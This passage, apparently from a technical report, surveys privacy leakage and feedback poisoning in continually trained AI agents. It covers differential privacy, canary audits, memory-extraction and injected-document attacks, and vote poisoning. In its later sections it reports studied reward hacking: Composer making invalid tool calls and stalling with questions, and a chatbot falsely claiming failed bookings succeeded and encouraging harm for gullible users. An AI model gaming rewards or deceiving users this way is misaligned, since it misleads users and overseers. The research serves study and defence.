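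The test conditions also favoured the attacker, because about half of the versions had been trained on the records. In one test on the 8-billion-parameter model, the attack identified 85% of those versions and 96% of its alarms were correct, which implies a false-alarm rate of roughly 3%. At that rate, if an attacker tested a list of guesses of which one in 100 was right, only about one alarm in five would be correct.

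Access to old versions varies between services. Fu and colleagues note that some providers, including OpenAI, keep dated versions available. The coding assistant replaces its adapter every five hours, so an attacker would have to choose the text in advance and record its score while each version is live. One query per version comes to 1,752 queries a year for each text, which a script could easily send. An attacker can record much less from a product that returns only text, without probabilities.

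Publishing fewer versions could help, but it would slow the collection of fresh feedback. Fu and colleagues tested three other defences: returning only a label, randomly disabling parts of the network during training, and differential privacy, which puts a mathematical limit on such leaks. All three could reduce the leakage, but they often made the model less useful.

### Extracting memories

An attacker can extract records from a text memory without using statistics. The agent searches its memory for relevant records and places them in the model's context, so the attacker only has to get the model to output them. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) describes such an attack, called MEXTRA, in which the attacker has an ordinary user's access and sees only the agent's output. Each prompt asks the model for the retrieved records in a form the agent can produce, since some agents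 can only click and type on web pages. A prompt exposes only the few records retrieved for it, so the attacker uses a language model to write many variants.

The test counts how many different past queries an attacker extracts. With 200 records in memory and 30 attacking prompts, an agent for hospital records disclosed 50 past queries and a shopping agent disclosed 26. The way the agent searched its memory made a large difference. The hospital agent matched texts by spelling and the shopping agent by meaning, and when the researchers switched the shopping agent to matching by spelling, it disclosed 46. With a larger memory, the hospital agent disclosed more records but a smaller share of them, 31 of 50 compared with 59 of 500.

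In these experiments all users shared one memory, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation. Separate memories would have stopped one user's search from returning another user's records, so the numbers apply much better to a pooled store, such as the coding assistant's shared skills, than to the assistant's separate user memories.

Isolating each user's memory does not stop every attack. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) examines attacks triggered while the victim is using an agent that already isolates each user's long-term memory. Isolation controls whose records the agent may search, so the agent can still search the victim's records during the victim's own session. If it then reads a document containing malicious instructions, it could follow them and send those records elsewhere. Lin and colleagues cite a related attack, SPORE, in which stored secrets leak through the values that an agent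 passes to outside tools in later sessions.

#### What the memories contain

Two studies of ChatGPT indicate how much there is to extract. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 80 people donated chat histories that they had obtained under European data-protection law. Of these histories, 65 contained memory entries, 2,050 in all. In a keyword search, only 84 entries followed a message with an explicit request, such as "remember" or "note that", which suggests that the system created the other 96% without being asked.

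A keyword search can miss an indirect or misspelled request. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) searched in four languages and allowed for misspellings. They found no request behind 95.4% of 7,051 entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The close agreement between two very different groups makes the 96% figure credible, though only for the previous version of ChatGPT's memory.

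Dash and colleagues found personal data in 28% of memory entries. By an overlapping measure, 7% of entries contained data in the categories that European law protects most strictly, such as health and religion. About 35% of participants had health information in memory, although according to OpenAI's documentation the system should not save sensitive details unless asked. These percentages are rough because a language model labelled the entries, and its labels matched those of human reviewers only 74% of the time on average.

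Zaman and Hoque classed 41% of entries as health-related, but most of these recorded an age, sex or occupation that the user had given as background. Symptoms and stigmatised conditions together made up less than 4% of all entries. Zaman and Hoque argue that the system turns passing symptoms into permanent traits, citing examples such as a note that a user "experiences a persistent dry cough". But in their own counts, symptoms made up 16% of the health disclosures in conversations and only 4% of those in memory. The system apparently saved symptoms less readily than other health details, though the ones it saved could remain in memory after the illness had passed.

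Neither study measured leakage. They counted what was there for an attacker, or for anyone else with access to the account.

### One illness in four places

Suppose an engineer tells the coding assistant, just once, that he is having chemotherapy, so it should not schedule releases on Thursday mornings for the next two months.

| Place | What it may hold | Who could learn from it | How to test for it |
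|---|---|---|---|
| Session log | His exact words | Staff with access, or an intruder | Search the log |
| Summary in his memory | "Has chemotherapy on Thursday mornings" | Anyone who gets his agent to reveal its notes | Try to extract the note |
| Shared skill | "Avoid releases on Thursday mornings" | Everyone who can read or run the skill | Ask a reader what they can infer |
| Shared adapter | A small change in the probability of related text | Users who save scores from successive versions | Score the sentence before and after the update |

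The log is the most complete record, but few people can read it. The summary leaves out the words "for the next two months", so the assistant may still treat him as a patient a year later. The skill doesn't mention illness, but a teammate who knows that he runs the releases and is away every Thursday may still guess that he is ill.

Several observers can also combine what they know. Lin and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that remembers a medical restriction. The cloud host can see that the assistant consulted its memory, and the booking service can see the time it chose. Neither sees the restriction itself, but together they know more than either does alone.

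Learning about the illness from the adapter takes the most work. An attacker has to guess a sentence, such as one that gives the user's name and treatment, and record the model's score for it before and after the update that trained on the user's session. If the user's name never appears in the session, even a successful test may reveal only that some user had chemotherapy. If the operator uses reinforcement learning and the assistant replied only that it had changed the schedule, there may be almost nothing to detect.

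If the operator fine-tunes on full sessions, an attacker who compares model versions could date the engineer's remark to within five hours. Fu and colleagues give the example of someone who asks an online service many health questions during an illness and later has them removed. An attacker who finds out when those questions entered and left the training data has a rough timeline of the illness. The engineer's single remark would reveal only a date. If he had mentioned his treatment every Thursday, an attacker could use a series of about nine updates to work out roughly when it began and ended.

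### Auditing with planted secrets

Made-up secrets, often called canaries, let an operator test all four routes without putting anyone's real secrets at risk. For the coding assistant, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Set up a private copy of the assistant, so that the test data never reaches customers.
2. Invent several hundred facts about fictional users. Give each fact a random code and write it in the style of a real session. For each one, prepare decoys that differ only in the code and never enter the system.
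3. Toss a coin to decide whether each fact goes in. Submit the chosen ones through ordinary test accounts and note the time. Mention some of them once and others ten times, and put a few in accounts that have opted out of training.
4. Search the logs, memories, summaries and skills for the codes. Then have people look for reworded versions.
5. Score the facts and their decoys on the versions just before and just after the update, and again several updates later.
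6. Try to extract the facts from other accounts, and from a test account that opens a hostile document.

Finding a code in a place where it should never be, such as a shared skill, is already a failure. The adapter needs a statistical test. Let *α* be the share of runs without the secret in which the test wrongly reports it, and *β* the share of runs with the secret in which the test misses it. Michel and colleagues use these error rates to find a minimum for *ε*, the number that expresses the limit in differential privacy. A higher *ε* means that more can leak:

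*ε* ≥ ln[(1 − *δ* − *β*) / *α*]

Here *δ* is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails. The auditor also computes the formula with *α* and *β* swapped, and uses the larger result.

Suppose the operator repeats one update 400 times on the private copy and includes the secret in half of the runs. The test is positive for 60 of the 200 runs with the secret and 2 of the 200 without it, so *α* is 0.01 and *β* is 0.70. With *δ* set to zero, *ε* is at least ln(0.30 / 0.01), or 3.4. But two false alarms are too few to estimate *α* precisely. Using the upper ends of 95% confidence intervals, about 0.036 for *α* and 0.76 for *β*, lowers the minimum to about 1.9. The repeated runs take a lot of compute, but hundreds of secrets planted in a single run would not count as independent trials.

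An assistant may still leak private information even if an audit finds nothing, because the audit establishes only a minimum for the attack the auditor tried, and a better attack could raise it. Michel and colleagues cite earlier work in which audits demonstrated leakage five to ten times smaller than the proven upper limit, and the true figure could lie anywhere between the two. Their own audits revealed more when the attacker could read the model's weights than when the attacker saw only its scores, so a test through the chat window is a weak check on what an insider could learn.

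The number of secrets tested matters too. If none of 200 independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 1.5%, or 150 of the 10,000 users. Unusual records tend to leak more than typical ones, so tests with random codes may overstate the risk to an ordinary session. They may also understate the risk to someone who mentions the same illness every week. Searching for codes will miss indirect disclosures, such as a rule about Thursday mornings that points to the chemotherapy patient. A clean result applies only to the versions the operator tested, and the live assistant gets a new adapter every five hours.

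## Limiting privacy loss over repeated updates

Differential privacy sets a maximum on how much an agent can leak, whereas an audit gives a minimum. The operator adds random noise while computing an update, and the amount of noise limits how much the result can depend on any one protected unit, the piece of data that the guarantee covers. The limit holds against every attack, including unknown ones. But it applies only to the unit the operator chose and the outputs the operator counted, and both are easy to get wrong for an assistant with 1,752 releases a year.

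### The definition

Imagine running the same training procedure on two datasets that differ in one unit, for example with and without one session. Because of the noise, each run could end in many different results. The procedure *A* is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for any two such datasets *D* and *D*′ and any set *O* of possible results,

Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *O*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*A*(*D*′) ∈ *O*] + *δ*

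When *δ* is zero, no result can be more than e^*ε* times as likely with the session as without it. That factor is about 1.01 at *ε* = 0.01, 2.7 at *ε* = 1 and 148 at *ε* = 5. Suppose a rival company thinks there is a 1% chance that the session was in the training data. After studying the new adapter, it could reasonably raise that estimate to at most 2.7% if *ε* is 1, or at most 60% if *ε* is 5.

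The allowance for failure, *δ*, has to be tiny, because a program that published the entire history of one random user out of 10,000 would satisfy the definition with *ε* = 0 and *δ* = 1/10,000.

Differential privacy does not hide general lessons that the assistant would have learned anyway. If thousands of sessions show that deleting a database column before copying it loses data, the assistant can still learn to copy the column first.

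### A private update, step by step

Engineers call the usual method DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. For the coding assistant's shared adapter, it could work like this:

1. The software works out separately how each user's sessions would change the adapter. Each result is a list of numbers, one per weight, and the list has an overall length, like an arrow.
2. It shrinks any contribution longer than a cap, *C*. With a cap of 1, it divides a contribution of length 4 by four.
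3. It adds up the contributions, then adds random noise to every number in the total.
4. It changes the adapter by the noisy total and enters the *ε* and *δ* for this update in a ledger.

The cap on each user's contribution is necessary because no fixed amount of noise could hide a contribution of unlimited size. The cap also limits how far one hostile user can push an update.

A common formula sets the standard deviation of the noise at *C*√(2 ln(1.25/*δ*)) / *ε*, where *C* is the largest contribution one user can make. With *ε* = 0.01 and *δ* = 10⁻⁹, that is about 650 times *C*. A change that 5,000 users' sessions support would still stand out from the noise in a single update, but one that only 50 users support would not. If those 50 kept supporting it, their combined contribution would grow in proportion to the number of updates, while the noise would grow only with the square root of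 that number. The assistant could therefore learn the change eventually, but each update would add to those users' privacy loss.

The noise protects users from people who see the adapter, but not from the operator, whose software has to read the raw sessions to compute the update.

### One record, one fact or one person

The steps above cap each user's contribution. Ordinary DP-SGD caps each training example instead, which gives a person with many examples a much weaker guarantee than the published *ε* suggests. Lin and colleagues give the general conversion. If changing one fact would change *k* records, *ε* becomes *kε*, and *δ* becomes

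*δ* × (1 + e^*ε* + e^(2*ε*) + … + e^((*k*−1)*ε*))

Suppose the engineer mentions Orbit, her unannounced product, in five sessions, and the guarantee for each session has *ε* = 1. The guarantee protecting the fact that Orbit exists then has *ε* = 5, and *δ* is multiplied by 1 + 2.7 + 7.4 + 20.1 + 54.6, or about 86, so a *δ* of one in a million becomes roughly one in 12,000. This conversion gives the worst case for methods that don't account for which sessions belong to the same user. Capping and adding noise per user, as in the steps above, avoids the steep growth in *δ*.

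Even a guarantee that covers each user's whole history may not keep the name Orbit secret. If 20 engineers on the team all mention it, hiding one engineer's data still leaves the other 19, so the conversion applies again with *k* = 20. A company that wants to keep a product secret needs a guarantee that protects the whole company as one unit, and few operators could add enough noise to provide that and still learn much.

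Some methods protect only part of a record. When an agent learns from users' choices between two answers, for example, a method may hide only the choice and treat the request and both answers as public. Lin and colleagues point out that this doesn't remove the main exposure if the private facts are in the text. For the coding assistant, such a guarantee might cover an engineer's thumbs-down but not the password in the file she was rating.

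*Token-Level Privacy in Large Language Models* (Harel, Gilboa and Pinter, 2025) describes a method for protecting individual tokens in text sent to a remote model. It uses a variant of differential privacy in which the limit on privacy loss loosens as two tokens become less alike. This *ε* is not comparable with the *ε* for a session or a user, so a buyer should check what unit each product's *ε* covers before comparing the values.

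Widening the unit of protection can make a model much less accurate. In a small experiment, Lin and colleagues trained a simple model on people's preferences with *ε* fixed at 16. When they widened the protection from one choice to 16, balanced accuracy fell from 79.1% to 57.2% on invented profiles, where guessing would score 50%. On film ratings from 24 real users, it fell from 55.6% to 50.2%, but this is weaker evidence because the model reached only 56.3% without any noise.

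### Adding up a year of updates

Suppose all 1,752 updates in a year use one engineer's data, each with *ε* = 0.01. Simple addition gives a total *ε* of about 17.5, and e^17.5 is about 40 million, so the privacy guarantee is almost meaningless.

Simple addition assumes that every release reveals as much as it possibly could, and always in the same direction. In fact the noise makes some releases look slightly more likely with the engineer's data and others slightly less likely, so much of the evidence cancels out. A standard theorem, advanced composition, uses this to prove a smaller total at the price of a small extra failure probability *δ*′. For *k* updates the total is

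*ε*√(2*k* ln(1/*δ*′)) + *kε*(e^*ε* − 1)

With *δ*′ at 10⁻⁶, the two terms are 2.20 and 0.18, so the total *ε* is about 2.4. Any *δ* values from the individual updates are still added together. The saving depends on each update having a small *ε*. At an *ε* of 0.1 per update, simple addition gives a total of 175, and advanced composition still gives about 40.

Using each person's data less often can help more than better accounting. If the operator limits each user to contributing to one update a week, it could allow *ε* = 0.05 per update, which needs only a fifth of the noise, and the total over 52 updates would be about 2.0. However, the agent would learn more slowly from the most active users.

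If only one update uses a session and nothing reads the session again, its privacy loss is counted once, however many updates follow. Later adapters build on the noisy adapter from that update, and further computation on that adapter can't reveal more about the session than it already did. This fits Michel and colleagues' finding that an old record stays as exposed as it was on the day it was released.

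A user's total privacy loss can only increase as an agent is repeatedly trained on their data. An operator can cap the total for each user and stop training on that person's data when the next update would exceed the cap. Lin and colleagues note that renewed consent does not reset past loss. A user who agrees to another year of training can allow a higher total, but the models already trained on their data remain public.

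### Tree aggregation and Gboard

Many privacy-loss calculations for DP-SGD rely on random sampling. If each update uses a random 1% of the data, an observer doesn't know whether a particular person's data was included, so each update causes less privacy loss. This reduction is hard to apply to the coding assistant, because each five-hour batch comes from whoever was working at the time.

Tree aggregation does not require random sampling. In the simplest form of training, the adapter equals its starting point plus the running total of all changes so far. The operator could add noise to each change and sum the results. Each record would then affect only one noisy number, but after 1,752 updates the noise in the running total would be √1,752, or about 42, times the noise in one update. Alternatively, the operator could add fresh noise to each new running total. That would keep the noise in each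 total small, but a record from the first update would affect all 1,752 totals.

A tree of partial sums is a compromise. With eight updates, the software computes a noisy sum for each update, each pair (1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8), each half and the whole. A session in update 3 is included in four of these sums: 3, 3–4, 1–4 and 1–8. To get the running total after seven updates, the software adds the sums for 1–4, 5–6 and 7, so the total contains noise from three sums instead of seven.

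A tree for 1,752 updates needs 2,048 places at the bottom, so it has 12 levels. A record used once enters at most 12 partial sums, and each running total combines at most ten partial sums. To hide a record that enters 12 sums, the noise in each must be √12, or about 3.5, times as large as for one sum. The noise in any running total is then at most √10 × √12, or about 11, times the original amount, compared with 42 times without the tree.

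The training method DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader) computes each new version of the weights from such noisy totals. According to Lin and colleagues, Google uses it in production for Gboard, its phone keyboard, with a cap on each device's contribution and limits on how often a device takes part. The limits on participation are essential because a phone that joined 50 updates would contribute 50 times to the sum at the top of the tree, and the noise there would have to hide all 50 contributions. Because the cap applies per device, a person who types on both a phone and a tablet may have twice the exposure that the stated *ε* implies.

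Gboard is the most relevant precedent for the coding assistant because it shows that a company can run this kind of training on a real product. But a phone keyboard has so many users that each can contribute rarely. The coding assistant, with 10,000 users and an update every five hours, has far fewer people to hide each contribution among.

### When training reuses old data

Each time replay puts an old example back into training, observers get another chance to detect it. If a replayed session enters 100 more updates, the limit of 12 partial sums no longer applies. Other accounting methods can handle repeated use, but the operator has to plan for it in advance, so reusing examples whenever they seem helpful invalidates the privacy calculation.

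In *Lifelong DP*, Lai, Hu and colleagues (2022) look for a privacy guarantee that stays the same however many tasks a model learns. They assume that an attacker sees the weights after every task. They first show that the privacy losses from successive releases add up, so an operator who divides a fixed total loss among *m* tasks has to add more noise as *m* grows.

Their solution is to add noise once, to the data and to the formula that training tries to minimise, instead of adding it to every update. The software then stores old examples as noisy batches. Training can reuse a batch any number of times at no further cost, because it never goes back to the raw data. The proof requires that:

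- each record belongs to exactly one batch, and the batches never change or overlap;
- the software draws the noise once and keeps it;
- every task has the same privacy budget.

Drawing fresh random samples from the old examples would violate these conditions, since the samples could overlap and one record could appear in many of them. The CLaaS prototype samples from its buffer this way. The proof also covers one record at a time, so a fact that appears in several tasks needs a separate calculation. Lin and colleagues add that the guarantee would not cover a summary made from the raw data and released separately.

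Lai and colleagues tested the method on small classifiers. In one test, a network learned 20 versions of a handwritten-digit task in turn, each with the pixels in a different order. At *ε* = 0.5, their method averaged 47.7% accuracy at the end, compared with 10.4% for a version that divided its privacy budget among the tasks. A network without noise scored about 23 percentage points higher than theirs. On motion data from the phones of 116 people, the gap was only one percentage point (61.3% at *ε* = 0.2 and 62.3% without noise), but that test had only four tasks.

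The digit test also shows why forgetting scores can mislead in private training. The version that divided its budget had the lowest average forgetting, 0.012, compared with 0.305 for Lai and colleagues' method and 0.162 without noise. But it had learned almost nothing it could forget, since its accuracy was 10.4%, roughly what guessing among ten digits would give.

### More noise for sensitive words

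Most words in a session are harmless, and adding the same noise to all of them wastes accuracy. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Forget What's Sensitive, Remember What Matters*, propose a method called PeCL that varies the noise from token to token. It scores a token as more sensitive if the model finds it surprising or if it is typical of only a few tasks. It then gives the token a privacy budget between 1 and 10,

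*ε* = 1 + 9 × (1 − score)²

and adds matching noise to the token's embedding before the model processes it. A second part of the method restricts changes to adapter weights that mattered for earlier tasks.

If the score depended only on surprise, it would be one minus the probability that the model gave the token. A token given 90% probability would get *ε* = 8.3 and little noise, while one given 1% would get *ε* = 1 and much more. This is sensible for a random password, but surprise doesn't always track sensitivity. The name of an obscure public library would get heavy noise, and "password123" might get very little. If the operator scores tokens with the model it is training, a secret that comes up repeatedly would become more predictable and get less protection each time.

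In a test with six tasks, PeCL's final accuracies average 0.557 (the paper reports 0.573), compared with 0.434 for the best of the other private methods that learned the tasks one after another. PeCL also beat two models trained on all the tasks together. The paper labels these models upper bounds, but they are not true upper bounds because both were trained with less selective noise.

Zhan and colleagues measured accuracy and forgetting, but did not test whether an attacker could extract secrets or identify training records. The guarantee covers a single token. An address of eight tokens, each with *ε* = 1, has *ε* = 8 under the general conversion, and every later use of the address adds to the total. Lin and colleagues also point out that changing one fact can change the scores of other tokens, and so the amount of noise they receive, which can reveal information. A complete proof would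 have to cover the scoring as well as the noise.

PeCL is a promising way to make private training more accurate, but operators shouldn't present its token-level *ε* to customers as a limit on what others can learn about them.

### Protecting a memory that serves one person

Privacy guarantees for a shared adapter hide each user among many others, but a separate memory holds only one user's data. If the guarantee covers that user's whole history, the memory has to behave almost as if it belonged to someone else, which defeats the purpose of having it.

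A short calculation makes this precise. Suppose half of all engineers want tabs and half want spaces, and the assistant should pick correctly with probability *p* in both cases. Swapping a tabs user's history for a spaces user's may change the chance of any choice by a factor of at most e^*ε*. The assistant picks tabs with probability *p* for the first user and 1 − *p* for the second, so *p* ≤ e^*ε*(1 − *p*), which gives

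*p* ≤ e^*ε* / (1 + e^*ε*)

At *ε* = 1 the assistant can be right at most 73% of the time, and at *ε* = 0.1 at most 52.5%, even if the user has stated the preference a hundred times. These limits apply to choices that an outsider can see, so the assistant can still use the preference freely where only the user looks.

The practical alternative is to protect a smaller part of the history, such as one fact, one kind of attribute or one week. The assistant can then learn that the engineer likes tabs while limiting what outsiders can infer about his chemotherapy.

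#### A combined limit for prompts and memory

A fact in one person's history can influence several carriers at once. Lin and colleagues work out a combined limit for a scheduling agent whose user can't attend evening appointments. The fact affects the agent's standing prompt, which it revises from past sessions, and its memory, which it reads when booking. An outsider sees the finished prompt, the agent's messages and the booking. The total has three parts:

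(*Kε*₀ + *ε*ᵥ + *B*, *Kδ*₀)

- *K* is the number of private calls to write candidate prompts, each of which costs (*ε*₀, *δ*₀).
- *ε*ᵥ is the cost of choosing the best candidate by testing it on the user's past sessions.
- *B* is the budget for reading the relevant kind of fact from memory.

In the example, the agent writes four candidate prompts with at most eight calls each. The 32 calls add 0.025 each to *ε*, or 0.80 in all. Choosing a prompt adds 0.30 and two memory reads add 0.25 each, so the total *ε* is 1.60, with *δ* = 6.4 × 10⁻⁷. Each call produces at most one token, so these prompts are at most eight tokens long. At the same *ε* per call, writing four prompts of 200 tokens would add 20.

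The limit also holds only if failed attempts and retries count as calls. Only a trusted program on the user's side may hold the raw history and the rejected prompts, and the layout of the memory must not depend on the fact. Everything the outsider sees, including message timing and errors, must come from the protected outputs and public information.

A single shortcut is enough to break the guarantee. If the booking step reads the raw memory and picks an evening slot whenever the user is free, an outsider who sees an evening booking knows for certain that the restriction doesn't exist, so the guarantee fails for every *δ* below 1. It also fails if the agent makes an extra write to a cloud store only when the restriction exists, because that write reveals the restriction to anyone who can see the store's logs.

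That shortcut would make an agent more useful. But if the agent must never book evenings for users who can't attend them, the definition allows it to book evenings for other users with probability at most *δ*, which is practically never. The agent in the example therefore chooses only between two daytime slots for everyone. Lin and colleagues analysed this agent but did not build it.

One component, DP-MemView, has test results. It answers each request by choosing at random among prepared views of the memory, favouring the more useful ones, and uses a generic view once the privacy budget runs out. In a simulation with 16 requests and a budget of 2, an auditor trying to tell two users' histories apart scored 0.49, no better than chance (0.5). Sending only the notes relevant to each task raised the auditor's score to 0.83. The usefulness score was 0.506 with DP-MemView and 0.524 with the relevant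 notes, so the protection reduced usefulness only slightly in this test. The simulation used synthetic histories and added no new notes to the memory as it ran.

### Measures that do not add noise

Operators often prefer to keep raw data away from an observer instead of using differential privacy, which limits what the observer can infer from noisy outputs. The two approaches address different problems, and an operator can combine them.

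| Measure | Who can no longer see the raw data | What it depends on | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local storage | The company's servers | A secure device | Notes sent with a request, and summaries that leave the device |
| Placeholders | The cloud memory | Software that finds every sensitive phrase | Patterns among the placeholders, and the agent's actions |
| Secure hardware | The company running the server | Sound hardware and proof of which program is running | The agent's answers, and anything the design leaves visible |
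| Noise in training | Nobody | Caps and a complete ledger | A limited amount, through the released model |

**Local storage** keeps a user's memory on their device. HomeLLaMA, a home assistant that Lin and colleagues review, stores each household's profile locally and contacts a cloud model only after disguising the request and getting the user's approval. Ten people rated its personalisation in a 25-day lab study. The coding assistant could keep its notes on the engineer's laptop, but if its main model runs in the cloud, it has to send the relevant notes there with each request. An intruder could then steal less from the company's database, but the company could still see the notes it receives.

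**Placeholders** replace sensitive details when the agent writes to memory. MemPrivacy finds sensitive phrases on the user's device and replaces each with a label for its type before the text goes to the cloud. The device keeps the list that turns labels back into phrases. A note that the engineer has chemotherapy on Thursday mornings might become "has [treatment] on [day]". Any phrase the software misses goes to the cloud unchanged. Even if it catches every phrase, a habit such as avoiding Thursday releases can still hint at the treatment. SP-Mem shows the agent a cleaned version by default and restores exact values only when a task needs them and the user agrees. Its tests used invented people and simulated consent.

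Masking can also make a memory much less useful. MemJoin is a test in which private relationships emerge only when an agent combines several records. Masking the values the agent retrieved cut disclosure from 13.9% of cases to none, but task completion fell from 20.2% to 5.2%. Removing only the shared details that linked the records left disclosure at 5.6% and completion at 19.2%, while refusals doubled to about 14%. The second approach is probably better for most users, though completion was low in every condition.

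Write-time filters can also exclude information altogether. HealthJev, for example, screens health conversations before details enter a user's memory. In a simulation by Kaneko and colleagues, described by Lin and colleagues, anonymising summaries and telling the agent not to mention personal attributes before the user did both reduced what an observer could infer from the memory. The instruction kept conversations more coherent, and it worked partly because users disclose less when the agent doesn't bring up private matters, which left less to store.

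**Secure hardware** lets a server process data in a protected area that the server's owner can't read. Opal, a private memory system, uses this protection to search, summarise and expire a user's notes. It also disguises which records it accesses, because the server's owner could learn something from when a record is opened, even without reading it. Opal's proof covers histories that produce the same visible pattern of operations. It doesn't cover attacks that measure physical side effects of the computation, such as timing. A summary can also remain after the note it was based on has expired.

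None of these measures limits what the agent reveals through its permitted outputs. If the coding assistant trained its shared adapter inside secure hardware, the company's staff could not read the sessions, but all 10,000 users would still receive an adapter shaped by those sessions. Noise limits what the adapter reveals but leaves the sessions readable on the company's servers. An operator that promises to keep sessions private from both other customers and its own staff needs both kinds of protection.

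## How mistaken or hostile feedback changes a shared model

Private training caps how much each user can contribute. Without that cap, an account that sends more feedback has more influence over the shared adapter, whether or not the feedback is right.

### From a reaction to a change in the weights

The coding assistant's software can treat several kinds of reaction as signs of quality, and honest users can mislead it with any of them.

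| Reaction | What the software assumes | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | The reply was good or bad | The user rated the tone, or clicked before running the code |
| Accepted suggestion | The suggestion was useful | The user took it as a rough draft and rewrote it later |
| Edit that stays in the code | The edit was correct | Nobody has run that part of the program yet |
| Complaint in the next message | The reply failed | The user changed their mind about the task |

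A hostile user can produce all four reactions on purpose, after choosing the request and the files that shape what the assistant writes.

Few users react to replies, so an operator may train a second model, called a reward model, to predict reactions and score replies that nobody rated. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this for its chatbot. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages, and the researchers raised that share to 10% in the reward model's training set of a million examples. They then trained the chatbot to score well with this reward model and two others, for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them.

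Raising the share of messages with hearts from one in 1,000 to one in ten makes each of them count about 111 times as much relative to a message without a heart. Messages with hearts from hostile users gain the same weight. Han and colleagues kept adversarial examples in the data and relied on the safety reward to counteract them.

Other methods train on the ratings directly. One is Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which needs only a thumbs up or down for each reply. Let *r* be the logarithm of the reply's probability under the model in training, divided by its probability under a fixed reference copy. KTO adjusts the weights to reduce

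loss = 1 − σ(*fβ*(*r* − *z*))

Here *f* is +1 for a thumbs up and −1 for a thumbs down, *β* sets the sensitivity, *z* measures how far the model's replies have moved overall, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. A thumbs up makes the reply more likely, and a thumbs down makes it less likely. The curve is steepest where *r* equals *z*, so a rating has the largest effect before training has moved that particular reply. The formula does not depend on who gave the rating or whether the reply deserved it.

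### Why the overall share misleads

Even when hostile ratings are a small share of an update, they can be a large share of the feedback on one topic. Suppose an update uses 10,000 ratings and 50 of them, or 0.5%, are hostile. If all 50 concern one small logging library, and only 80 honest ratings do, then 50 of the 130 ratings on that library, or 38%, are hostile.

Fifty hostile ratings can be enough to reverse what the model learns. Suppose 64 of the 80 honest users prefer the safe way to configure the library and 16 prefer an unsafe one. Adding the hostile ratings puts the unsafe way ahead, 66 to 64. The other 9,870 ratings change the same adapter, but they concern different questions and do little to correct this error.

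An operator should count hostile and mistaken ratings separately for each topic, because a batch in which 99.5% of the ratings are honest can still train the model to give wrong answers about anything that few people use.

### Errors that need no attacker

The first of the two faults in Cursor's rewards for Composer involved tool calls, the structured requests the model uses to read files and run commands. According to Jackson and colleagues, the training software originally discarded every example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because training penalized failed attempts but not invalid calls. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

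The second fault was harder to spot. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, and it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Suppose a good edit earns 1, a bad edit earns −1 and a question earns 0. If the chance of a good edit is *p*, editing earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, so asking a question earns more whenever *p* is below one half. Some of those questions are useful to the user, but Cursor's reward never shifted back towards editing, however many questions Composer asked. The share of replies with edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed the drop in monitoring and changed the reward.

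Meta's chatbot learned a similar shortcut. Users often give a heart to close a conversation warmly, and when the model was trained too strongly to earn hearts, it began repeating closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model also gave some proper refusals low scores, because people seldom give a heart to a refusal. These problems did not require anyone to lie about what they liked, and neither did the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

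Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward faults easier to notice, because real users are trying to get work done and object when the model cheats. They see each attempted cheat as, in effect, a bug report. This argument is reasonable for faults that users can see, such as an assistant that only asks questions, which a programmer will soon tire of. But the programmer may approve an edit without ever learning that it removed a security check.

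### Exploiting the users who are easiest to win over

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when some users reward bad behaviour. They repeatedly collected simulated ratings of the latest conversations with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and used KTO to train the model on them. Other language models played the users. The 128,000 starting situations covered therapy-like chats, travel bookings, advice on risky choices and political questions.

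In one experiment with the therapy-like chats, only 2% of the users gave positive ratings when the chatbot encouraged something harmful, such as drug use. These users' background descriptions suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour with them and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. The result also held when the descriptions did not say the users were gullible.

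The 98% majority did not prevent this because the other 2% supplied almost all the feedback in conversations with the telltale background. Two standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and one for toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

The booking experiment is closer to a coding agent's work. A booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see, and users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of travelling instead. In the therapy-like chats, adding ordinary safety training data helped little, even when it made up 75% of the total.

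The repeated cycle of release, rating and training is close to live learning, but the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues chose situations in which they expected trouble and wrote the rules by which these users rewarded it. They found the same general pattern in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The experiments show that this kind of targeting can develop without an attacker, but not how often it would do so among real programmers.

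Suppose 2% of the coding assistant's users, or 200 people, approve any change that passes the tests without reading the code. If their projects have something in common, such as a particular template, the adapter could learn to weaken the tests in those projects and write careful code everywhere else. Nobody has demonstrated this in a live coding product, but average satisfaction would be a poor way to detect it.

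### Poisoning through one user's votes

The best-known early case of hostile users spoiling a chatbot is Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day, after people got it to post racist messages. Tay shows how quickly people will try to corrupt a chatbot, but it is weak evidence about poisoned training because some of those posts only repeated what users had told it to say. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026), a more recent survey of threats, describes false ratings as one way to carry out what it calls live data poisoning. Its example is an AI travel agent that learns from feedback which flight providers users prefer.

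Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, measured how much one ordinary user could achieve using only prompts and votes. A user attacking the model this way cannot write its replies or edit its training data. Instead, the attacker writes a prompt that makes the model give a chosen false answer some of the time, then upvotes the replies that contain it and downvotes the others. The operator later trains the model on these votes together with everyone else's.

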